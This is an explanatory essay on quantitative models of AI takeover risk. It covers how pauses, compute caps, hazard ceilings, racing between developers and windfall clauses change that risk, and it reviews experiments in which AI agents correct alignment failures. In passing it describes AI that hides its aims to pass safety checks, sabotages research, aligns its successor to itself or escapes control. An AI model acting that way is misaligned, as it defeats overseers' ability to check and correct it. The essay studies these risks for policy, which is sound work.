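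If people could also choose when AGI arrives, those facing an initial risk of 50 percent would build it at once instead of waiting five years for it to arrive by default, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than if they had waited and launched without a pause. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on research being several times more productive once AGI exists, and on the unlaunched system doing no harm in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, if the world becomes more dangerous around that time and the death rate doubles during the pause, the best pause for an initial risk of 80 percent shortens from 2.2 to 1.3 years.

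Another version adds safety tests. People do not know the initial risk and consider seven values from 1 to 99 percent equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Depending on the results, people may wait longer or launch sooner. In a scenario with five years until AGI and 10 percent yearly progress before then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average launch risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. If AGI is available from the start, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People gain on average in both cases, because good results spare them a long wait for a system that was already fairly safe.

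### Danger from time and danger from progress

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), separate risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress. Gan applies their accounting to the takeoff period, with state hazard as the first kind and step hazard as the second. If nobody learns anything about safety, the cumulative hazard is

H = (state hazard at each level × months spent there, added up over all levels) + (step hazard of every advance).

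The pace of development affects only the contribution from state hazard. Suppose that at the normal pace state hazard contributes 0.4 to the cumulative hazard and step hazard contributes 0.1, both invented figures. The takeover probability is then 39 percent. Doubling the pace cuts the state hazard contribution to 0.2 and the probability to 26 percent. Halving the pace raises the contribution to 0.8 and the probability to 59 percent. If all the danger came from the advances themselves, the probability would be the same at any pace.

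Faster growth can also lower total risk by bringing safety spending forward. Bostrom summarises an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner in which humanity passes through a "time of perils", when it can build technologies that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and extra safety more. Faster growth therefore shortens the dangerous period and can raise the chance of long-run survival, even if it increases the danger in the near term.

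In that argument, safety increases with wealth, so slower growth delays both protection and danger. In Gan's model, safety increases with months of research, so slower development gives researchers more time before each dangerous advance. A slowdown of AI that left the rest of the economy growing would not fit either description exactly, because safety budgets could keep rising while researchers waited longer for stronger AI to study.

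### When safety research achieves nothing

Gan tests the extreme case in which safety research produces no knowledge, and adjusts the hazards so that the risk at full speed is still 75 percent. In this case, any measure that keeps the developer at dangerous levels for longer raises the risk.

A constant cap on capability research raises the takeover probability by 5.4 percentage points. The cap cuts this research from 50 to 7.7 percent of computing power, which slows the developer to 40 percent of its full-speed pace at any given capability and date. The takeoff period lasts 30 months instead of 18, but most of the added time comes at low capability, where the state hazard is small. At the start, each unit of capability takes about 2.5 times as long as it would at full speed. By the end, it takes only about 1.3 times as long, because the developer's computing power has grown in the meantime.

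A lag on research models, which lets a developer use only older AI to speed up its research, raises the probability of takeover by 16.8 percentage points. The AI Futures Project suggests a lag of about nine months. Gan uses 21 months, which in the model delays capability by up to a year, as the cap does. The lag slows research most when capability has recently risen fastest, because the permitted AI is then furthest behind the best available one. It therefore adds time near the end of the takeoff period, when each month is most dangerous.

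Gan's equations include only the lag's effect on speed, which leaves out one of the reasons for having a lag. The AI Futures Project expects the lag to delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. If weaker research assistants make each advance less dangerous, the lag reduces step hazard directly, even when dedicated safety research achieves nothing.

A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of takeover by 4.7 percentage points, although nobody learns anything during it. In this calculation, unlike the one Gan used to fit safety productivity, computing power keeps growing during the pause. After a year the developer has four times as much, so capability research then goes twice as fast as it would have at the same capability level without the pause. This advantage shrinks later, but even at the end each unit of capability takes only 74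 percent as long as it would have. The developer covers the whole capability range in 11.2 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the finish by 5.2 months.

Waiting with the first AI adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, and crossing the later levels faster removes 0.201. The cumulative hazard therefore falls by 0.173, which lowers the probability of takeover from 75 to 70.3 percent. This result depends on pausing while the AI is still fairly harmless. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because waiting then adds more hazard than the faster crossing removes. If state hazard were the same at every capability level, a pause at any date would raise the risk, because the whole takeoff would take longer.

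### Unused computing power after a pause

The 4.7-point improvement also depends on the assumption that step hazard per month rises in proportion to speed, which leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Gan notes that faster progress after a pause could add risk if the monthly hazard rises more than in proportion to speed.

The pause raises the takeover risk if we instead assume that each advance is twice as dangerous when the developer makes it twice as fast, so that doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard. If the total step hazard at full speed is unchanged, catching up after the 12-month pause adds about 0.28 of step hazard and avoids only 0.20 of state hazard. Including the hazard added by waiting, the takeover probability rises from 75 to about 78 percent. Nobody has measured how step hazard depends on speed, and this relationship determines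 whether the pause lowers or raises the risk when research achieves nothing.

Rapid advances may be more dangerous because developers have less time to test one system before they build the next, and other people have less time to adapt. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire, including an "overhang", in which hardware and algorithms improve during the pause and capability leaps when it ends. People would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker AI. Gan reports a similar warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

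A developer can avoid the leap by using less of its computing power for capability research when it resumes. After a year's pause, it needs 12.5 percent of that power instead of 50 percent to follow its original path at the original pace, and it can give the rest to customers or safety. The slower return helps when safety research works, because it leaves more time to learn. At the fitted productivity, a year's pause at the start, with research computing power moved into safety, leaves a 15 percent takeover risk if the developer then keeps to its original pace. In another of Gan's calculations, the developer returns to its full research share and the risk is 20 percent, but that pause begins at month 1.5, which may explain some of the difference.

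### Early and late delay

In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause works best at the very beginning, when the most hazard lies ahead and the AI in use is least dangerous. A later start is favoured if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or if safety knowledge becomes less useful as capability rises.

Gan combines the two changes in the table below. In every case the pause lasts 12 months, research computing power goes to safety, the developer returns to its original pace afterwards, and the risk without a pause is 75 percent.

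| Safety productivity at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause comes first | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times the start | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times the start | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Tripling productivity is not enough to justify delaying the pause, because a developer that delays goes through some of the danger without the knowledge it would have gained. Even when both changes apply, choosing the best month to pause improves the result by only about three percentage points. Whether the developer pauses matters far more than when, at least if it avoids the last few months.

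The AI Futures Project nevertheless cares most about slowing down late in the takeoff period, because it argues that haste is more dangerous then and that smarter AI can help with governance as well as alignment. It criticises a constant limit on research computing power because most of the time this adds comes while AI is still weak. But it also sees a benefit in that early time, since competitors can steal or copy less from a company that protects its models poorly while its AI is weaker.

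Bostrom's case for a late pause rests on two assumptions that differ from Gan's. The first, in Bostrom's basic model, is that an AGI nobody has launched carries no danger of its own. The harm from waiting is ordinary mortality, 2.5 percent a year or about 0.002 a month. In Gan's scenario, the developer is already using the AI, and at month 17 it carries a state hazard of 0.183 a month, almost 90 times as much. A late pause is therefore much more attractive if developers can study a powerful AI without giving it a chance to escape control. If they can't, they have to learn most of what they need before building it.

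The second concerns how much researchers can learn early. In Gan's fitted model, research removes 64 percent of later hazard a year from the first month onwards. Bostrom assumes 5 or 10 percent a year before AGI exists, and a rate of 70 percent only in the short burst after it arrives. The two periods do not match exactly, since Gan's begins when AI can already automate software engineering, and both sets of rates are judgments. But the gap is large enough to affect how much an early pause lowers the risk. If research at the start of Gan's takeoff period removed only 10 percent of later hazard a year, the 12-month pause that Gan used to fit the model would lower the risk from 75 percent to 72 percent, rather than to 40 percent.

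Gan tests ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research and later danger. A pause near the start, with research computing power moved into safety, lowers the probability of takeover in all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. The lag on research models, which delays development late, lowers the probability by as much as 36 points in some versions and raises it by as much as 12 in others. Late delay does better when safety research improves with capability or computing power. It also does better when danger continues after the takeoff period, because knowledge gained at the end can then still reduce that danger.

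Pausing early also carries a political risk that these calculations omit. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help more. A government that expects to get only one pause would have to weigh that risk against the protection gained from learning early.

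## What follows from not knowing how productive safety research is

Gan fitted safety productivity to a judgment about what a year's pause would achieve. Since nobody has measured it in units of hazard, the true value could be much lower or higher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that current AI makes safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. This is encouraging, but as Gan points out, a regulator still wouldn't know what value to assume.

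Whether a rule lowers or raises the takeover probability can depend on how productive safety research is. The table shows how five rules change that probability, in percentage points. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in every column. Gan sets four of the rules so that the longest delay to any level of capability is 12 months. The other rule, extra safety research in the third row, causes no delay.

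| Rule | Quarter of fitted productivity | Half | Fitted | 1.5 times fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | −15.3 | −34.7 | −58.6 | −68.1 |
| Pause, with research computing power moved into safety | −20.8 | −35.0 | −54.8 | −65.5 |
| Extra safety research, using customers' computing power | −7.4 | −14.9 | −29.1 | −41.0 |
| Lag on the AI used for research | +12.1 | +6.4 | −6.8 | −20.3 |
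| Ceiling on monthly hazard | +24.5 | +20.8 | −10.5 | −60.1 |

The ceiling, the AI Futures Project's preferred option, is the rule whose effect depends most on how productive safety research is. It slows a developer only once the hazard has reached the limit, so the delay comes when the AI already in use is most dangerous. If that research is unproductive, the developer spends extra months with a dangerous AI and learns little.

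Rules that fix shares of computing power also fix the dates of development, because capability in Gan's equations doesn't depend on safety knowledge. Under these rules, only the risk varies with productivity. A ceiling fixes the monthly hazard, so the delay varies instead. If the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, the ceiling that delays development by 12 months at the fitted productivity delays it by 25 months at half that productivity and by 52 months at a quarter.

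### Promising a ceiling and a deadline together

A government may want to limit both danger and delay, so Gan tests a promise to keep the hazard below a ceiling together with a promise to meet a deadline. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, close to the 1 percent in the AI Futures Project's example. The deadline requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months after its full-speed date, because a rival could overtake the developer at any level.

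The regulator has to make both promises before it knows how productive safety research is. Gan counts them as guaranteed only if they hold at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out. The lowest of these values is the productivity bound.

At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling at month 13.1. To see how much research would prevent this, start with the final AI. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Research has to halve it 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is about 57. With all its computing power in safety research and the fitted productivity, the developer needs 2.9 months for each halving, and therefore at least 17.2 months in total. The full-speed path takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30. Productivity must be at least

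17.2 / 30 = 0.57

of the fitted value. At half the fitted value, the halvings alone would take 34.4 months, so the final AI would arrive at least 16.4 months late. A regulator who wanted to keep the 12-month deadline at that productivity would have to raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month. Pausing at a different time wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes the fastest possible learning for the whole period. It is generous in other ways too. It leaves the developer no computing power to build the final AI, and it ignores step hazard. A productivity of 0.57 is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

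Gan repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent instead of 75 percent and gets 0.57 each time, because the ceiling falls in proportion to the hazard. If the risk were 25 percent but the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the same arithmetic would give a minimum of about 0.35.

A ceiling on monthly hazard also only weakly limits total risk. A developer that stayed exactly at 0.0492 for 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 1.48, which means a 77 percent chance of takeover, slightly higher than the chance at full speed. A limit on cumulative hazard would restrict the probability directly.

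### Learning first and developing afterwards

A regulator that can rule out productivity below 0.69 times the fitted value can keep both promises. Under Gan's policy, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months, during which capability does not advance. It then follows the full-speed path exactly one year late, putting 12.5 percent of its computing power into capability research and the rest into safety research.

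At a productivity of 0.69, the year of learning adds 1.96 to safety knowledge and the 18 months of development add another 2.78, which together divide the hazard by about 115. Without safety knowledge, the final AI's state and step hazards would total 5.64 a month, so this division brings the final hazard down to 0.049, just at the ceiling. The hazard is lower in every earlier month, and the takeover probability over the whole period is 8 percent. Developing at full speed with the same productivity would carry a risk of more than 75 percent, because the developer's ordinary safety research would also achieve less. If productivity equals the fitted value, the policy leaves a risk of 2 percent.

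Customers receive nothing for 30 months. They lose everything they would have received in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value of five years of services. The five-year loss is smaller because services improve so quickly that, at full speed, five years of them are worth almost 14 times as much as two years. With a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18, the policy needs a productivity of only 0.59, but customers wait 48 months and lose 43 percent of the five-year value.

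Better evidence about how productive safety research is would reduce the services customers lose under the promises. If the regulator could rule out every productivity below the fitted value, the developer could learn for 7.5 months and then leave customers 38.9 percent of its computing power. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent, and the highest risk the regulator would have to accept would still be about 8 percent.

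If the lowest possible productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy can keep both promises. Gan has not found a policy that works in this range or proved that none exists. Most of the gap between these values comes from step hazard. Learning first has to bring state and step hazard together below the ceiling, which takes one more halving and 17 percent more knowledge than the minimum calculation includes. The computing power needed for development adds another 3 percent. A policy that slowed down near the end might succeed below 0.69, and a stricter minimum that included step hazard might rule out part of the range.

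### If early knowledge doesn't carry over to stronger AI

The benefit of learning first depends on whether knowledge gained from the weakest AI still protects people from the strongest. Gan recalculates the bounds for two cases in which early research is less useful, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

| Assumption | Productivity any policy needs | Productivity at which learning first works |
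|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity, all knowledge lasts | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Productivity triples over the takeoff period | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early knowledge is still useful at the end | 0.49 | 1.07 |

If half the knowledge fades, even a regulator that was certain of the fitted productivity could not rely on learning first. The minimum for any policy also falls, because a developer that retains less knowledge can have the same 75 percent risk only if its AI is less dangerous to begin with. The calculation of this minimum ignores fading, so the true requirement could be well above 0.49. If productivity triples instead, the problem with learning first is that the developer does much of its research when research achieves least.

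With both changes together, a 12-month pause lowers the risk most, by 48 percentage points, if it starts at month 9.2. If the hazard must also stay below a ceiling of 0.15 a month, about three times the one above, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to keep the hazard below the ceiling in the final months, and by month 15.8 the developer has already reached the ceiling. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which lowers the risk by 43 percentage points. Under the original ceiling of 0.0492, no starting date works for a 12-month pause. An immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, because this calculation assumes the developer returns to its usual 5 percent safety share afterwards.

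### Limits that change as evidence arrives

A regulator may also be able to adjust its limit as it learns more. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and at the start nobody knows which. People learn about it by scaling it up, which they cannot undo, and by waiting, which delays any benefits. The firm developing it may learn more than the regulator. The firm also tolerates more risk than society would, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains.

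Koh and Sanguanmoo study an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses what it knows so far to decide where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and caps the technology's scale there. The firm can do as it likes below the cap. They prove that no rule gives society a better worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn.

The proof starts from the case where the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no rule can do better than direct control by the regulator. It then has to show that a better-informed firm does no worse under the speed limit. As an invented example, suppose society gains 10 if the technology is good and loses 30 if it is bad, while the firm gains 10 or loses 10. In a one-off decision, society wants to go ahead only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent, while the firm goes ahead whenever it is below 50 percent. So if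 the firm learns something that makes it hold back, society would want it to hold back too. When there are finitely many possible scales, the speed limit is also the only rule that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later.

Koh and Sanguanmoo then let a harmful technology become safe over time, for example through AI safety research, and assume that making it safe takes at least as long at larger scales. An adaptive speed limit still gives the best guarantee, but the right cap now depends on how quickly the technology becomes safe, so a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is cannot calculate the cap. Gan's productivity bound addresses that uncertainty, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee is for a regulator who doesn't know what the firm knows.

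### Comparing returns in safety and capability research

Some AI safety researchers think about how productive safety research is by comparing the work needed to build the next, stronger AI with the work needed to make that AI safe, given that the current one is safe.

Suppose a developer puts 95 percent of its research labour into capability and 5 percent into safety, and the next AI takes 1,900 researcher-years of capability work. By the time it is ready, safety research has received 100 researcher-years. That is enough if making the AI safe takes 80 researcher-years, but not if it takes 200. If AI made both kinds of researcher ten times as fast, the result would be the same but come sooner. These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows the real ones.

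This comparison shows that Gan's main scenario is pessimistic in assuming that safety knowledge grows at a constant monthly rate while capability research speeds up 28-fold. AI accounts for a factor of ten in that speedup. Each unit of capability gained at the end therefore comes with only 1/28 as much new safety knowledge as at the start. If AI helped safety research equally, safety productivity would also rise tenfold, but Gan tests at most a threefold rise with capability.

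Safety research may benefit less, however, because its results are harder to check. A developer can quickly see whether a new training method makes an AI better at programming. Checking whether a future AI would hide its aims is harder, since an AI that hides its aims would try to pass the check. But researchers can make progress on interpretability and oversight without a deceptive AI to study.

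Capability and safety research may also face the same obstacles. For example, if small experiments predict little about large systems, capability advances slowly and safety work is harder too. Assuming both a slow takeoff and highly productive safety research may therefore be too optimistic. But even an accurate comparison of labour would not give a value for research productivity in Gan's model, because it wouldn't show how much hazard remains when the safety work is only partly finished.

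### Experiments with automated safety researchers

Experiments can measure how quickly research corrects particular failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known failures in small AI models. These included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests.

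For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the results on three to five public tests and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger AI.

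Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. Anthropic reports scores from 26 to 96 percent across the ten failures. The leading methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is some evidence that safety knowledge carries over to stronger AI, although the takeoff period involves a much larger increase in capability.

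Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents could test and revise their ideas, which the humans could not, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 percent on average, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

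In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap in about 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

If takeover hazard were proportional to the remaining gap, these results would imply that the research was very productive. Closing 65 percent of the gap would add 1.05 to safety knowledge, about as much as the developer in Gan's scenario gains from a year of ordinary research. In the ten experiments on small models, two days of work would add as much as three and a half months to three years of ordinary research.

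There is no good reason to assume that hazard is proportional to these scores. The small models in the main experiments could not take over the world before or after the training, so the agents removed almost no takeover hazard from them. Much of the danger from a powerful AI might come from rare or new failures that nobody has a test for. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could contain serious errors that neither humans nor AI notice, which would raise estimates of productivity without lowering hazard.

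Tests can also miss serious problems in AI that companies already use. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved.

Harder problems may also take much longer to study. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Safety research could then progress more slowly than capability research, even if AI does most of the work in both.

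## How competition between developers sets the level of risk

The calculations so far treated a rival as a fixed deadline. In racing models, every developer chooses how careful to be, or how fast to go, based on what it expects from the others. Modellers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. The takeover probability at equilibrium can be far higher than the developers would choose if they decided together.

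### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, describe several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s.

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the probability that this AI does not take over is s. Skill raises a team's score and precautions lower it, so a team can make up for a lack of skill by taking fewer precautions.

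A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 after a takeover. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a takeover. Skill is equally likely to take any value from 0 to μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, but when μ is small, a team can overcome almost any difference in skill by cutting precautions.

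With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75 if neither knows its own skill or its rival's. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 / 1.5, or 0.67 percentage points. Each extra win is worth 0.75 to it, so it gains 0.005. But the chance of takeover also rises by 1 percentage point in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Neither team therefore gains from a small change. With both teams at 0.75, the takeover probability is 25 percent.

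If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses a safety level equal to half that skill. A team with a skill of 1.2 chooses 0.6 and beats a team with a skill of 0.8, which chooses 0.4. The takeover probability is 40 percent for this pair and averages 50 percent over all pairs.

If both teams know both skills, only the size of the lead matters. The weaker team could win by setting its safety level below the leader's by slightly more than the lead. The leader chooses the highest level at which the weaker team wouldn't find this worth the risk. That level is the lead divided by the enmity. With skills of 1.2 and 0.8, the leader chooses 0.4, so the takeover probability is 60 percent. The average over all pairs is 52 percent.

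The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, with μ still at 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In this model, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a strong reason to cut precautions. Knowing only their own skill can be safer or riskier than knowing everyone's, depending on the enmity between teams and how much skill matters.

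The risk is higher with five teams than with two at both levels of enmity, in every column of the table. But when each team knows only its own skill, the risk can be lower with five teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, for example, it is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the stronger of two.

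Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them and favouring technical approaches where taking risks gains little speed. They see less scope for controlling what teams know, partly because secrecy can make trust harder to build. Safety methods that slow teams down less would act like a larger μ, which lowers the risk in all three conditions.

### Sharing the prize

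If teams cut precautions because losing is so bad for them, an agreement to share the winnings should make them more careful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such an agreement to the race. Under a windfall clause, each firm promises to give a fraction τ of any extremely large AI profits to good causes. Firms may value these donations less than money they keep. The model measures this with a number d, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a takeover). The clause lowers the value of a safe win to 1 − τd and multiplies enmity by

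(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

In the race between two firms with an enmity of 1 and full knowledge of each other's skill, the average risk was 52 percent. Suppose d is 0.5. If both firms pledge half the windfall before they know their skills, their effective enmity falls to 0.67 and the risk to 38 percent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.31, because the extra safety is worth more to it than the money it may give away. If they pledge everything, neither firm has a reason to cut precautions, so the risk is zero and each firm's expected payoff is 0.5. Firms in this race gain from a full pledge as long as d is below about 0.76.

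Firms that already know who is ahead may also want to sign. If their skills are 1.2 and 0.8, the leader would run a 60 percent risk of takeover without a pledge and expect a payoff of 0.4. A pledge of 75 percent is the smallest that makes complete safety the leader's best choice, and it raises the leader's expected payoff to 0.625 and the other firm's from 0 to 0.375. Bova and colleagues find that more dangerous races generally make firms more willing to join, since they have less to lose. A leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway gains nothing by joining.

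The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. It also has to be enforceable after the race, and a firm that had just built a transformative AI might be powerful enough to ignore a contract. The model also assumes that winners can divide the prize and give it away. A firm that wanted to win for control, and could keep that control while donating the profits, would still have much of its enmity toward rivals.

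### Why developers race in Gan's model

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include calendar time, so it cannot show how much competition shortens the takeoff period. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts three developers into Gan's takeoff model, each with its own computing power and its own AI. Each developer chooses one constant share of its computing power for capability research, while its safety share stays at 5 percent. Competition in this model therefore raises risk by speeding up the takeoff rather than by reducing precautions.

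A takeover caused by any developer's AI destroys the value of all three developers. Otherwise, each keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize, such as market leadership, worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving first improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

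At a research share of 50 percent, slowing down enough to finish one month later removes 0.083 of cumulative hazard. To decide whether to slow down, a developer compares this with what the month costs. Arriving a month later lowers the value of its future profits by 0.25 percent (a discount rate of 3 percent a year), and falling a month behind its rivals lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent. But with three developers, each one's AI adds only a third as much hazard to the total as a change by all three would. The hazard removed when all three slow down by a month therefore has to reach

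3 × (0.0025 + 0.025) = 0.083

before one developer, acting alone, will accept the delay.

A common rule removes the 0.025 from this calculation, because no developer loses ground in the contest when everyone slows down together. It also removes the factor of three, because the industry as a whole counts all of the hazard. The industry should then accept a month's delay whenever the delay removes at least 0.0025 of hazard. Gan calls the two thirds that a single developer leaves out the hazard externality, which is the part of the danger that a developer's speed imposes on others.

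| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Takeover probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race and count all hazard from their own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They act separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

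The first row contains inputs. The 18 months and 75 percent are the usual values, and Gan reproduces the usual 50 percent research share by choosing how strongly a head start affects the prize. The model therefore gives no independent evidence that real developers race this hard. It does show that, if they do, discounting and the hazard externality cannot fully explain it. Together they would account for developers giving up only 0.0075 of hazard reduction to save a month, but at this speed developers give up 0.083.

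The best common rule's length of 69 months depends heavily on the low cost of waiting. Under that rule, the 3 percent annual discount rate is the only reason to finish at all. If waiting cost the industry three times as much, the best common rule would take 55 months and leave a 12 percent risk, as in the third row. Gan also chooses the rule that is best for the developers, leaving out customers' losses from waiting and everyone else's losses from a takeover. A government that feared a foreign rival might not allow either delay. With a limit of 12 months, the best common research share leaves a 47 percent risk.

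### How much of the risk comes from the contest

A modeller who divides the danger between the contest for the prize and the hazard externality will get different fractions depending on which one is removed first.

The risk is 75 percent when developers race and 5.8 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If developers first count all the hazard from their own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

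The contest between developers and each developer's undercounting of the hazard from its research multiply each other's effects. The contest adds 0.025 to the required hazard reduction if a developer counts all the hazard from its research, but 0.075 if it counts a third. The effect attributed to each cause therefore depends on the order in which the modeller removes them, because the effect of the first one removed includes this interaction.

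At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the hazard externality becomes more important. A month's delay removes less hazard when the hazard is lower, so a much weaker contest can keep developers at a 50 percent research share. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent. Below a full-speed risk of about 12 percent, the race in the model can be explained without a contest, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers past a 50 percent research share.

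Policies that make the prize less dependent on speed, such as a windfall clause, would help most in Gan's high-risk case. In the low-risk case, making developers pay for the danger they impose on others would lower their research share further, from 5.2 percent to 3.1 percent.

### Safety quotas, pledges and the White House Accord

In Gan's model, requiring more safety research without regulating speed lowers risk much less than a common rule on research shares. Raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk of the race only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Developers respond by moving faster, which offsets part of the extra safety. The common rule lowers the risk to 5.8 percent with a 5 percent safety share, and to 4.1 percent with a 25 percent share.

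Restraint by one developer also reduces the risk relatively little. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If it instead cuts its share to 5 percent, the risk falls to 65 percent, compared with 40 percent if all three do. A voluntary promise by all three would be unstable, because each could gain by secretly speeding up.

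Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their AI, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't mention the speed of development. In the model, each developer therefore gains as much from speeding up as before, and this would still be true if Congress made the four measures compulsory. The audits can still lower risk by making developers do more or better safety research. Even if they led every company to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the risk would still be 53.6 percent.

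That figure leaves out possible effects of an audit that Gan's equations don't include, such as the withdrawal of a dangerous AI. In practice, competitors that agree on how fast to develop their products may break competition law. Gan argues that regulators can distinguish standards for research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Publishing research could slow the race without any limit on speed. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about capability, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each developer's research would then raise the danger of the AI that all of them share. In this ideal case, they would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about who is ahead makes races more dangerous, but in Gan's case publication prevents anyone from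 getting ahead. Actual publication would work less well, because developers can delay it or keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read it too.

### The effect of more competitors

Gan finds that two racing developers choose a research share of 11 percent and run a 53 percent risk. Four or five developers use all the computing power left over from the fixed safety share, and the risk is 81 percent. Each added developer brings its own computing power, but Gan scales the hazard so that the total at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its full hazard, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases calculated, from one developer to five.

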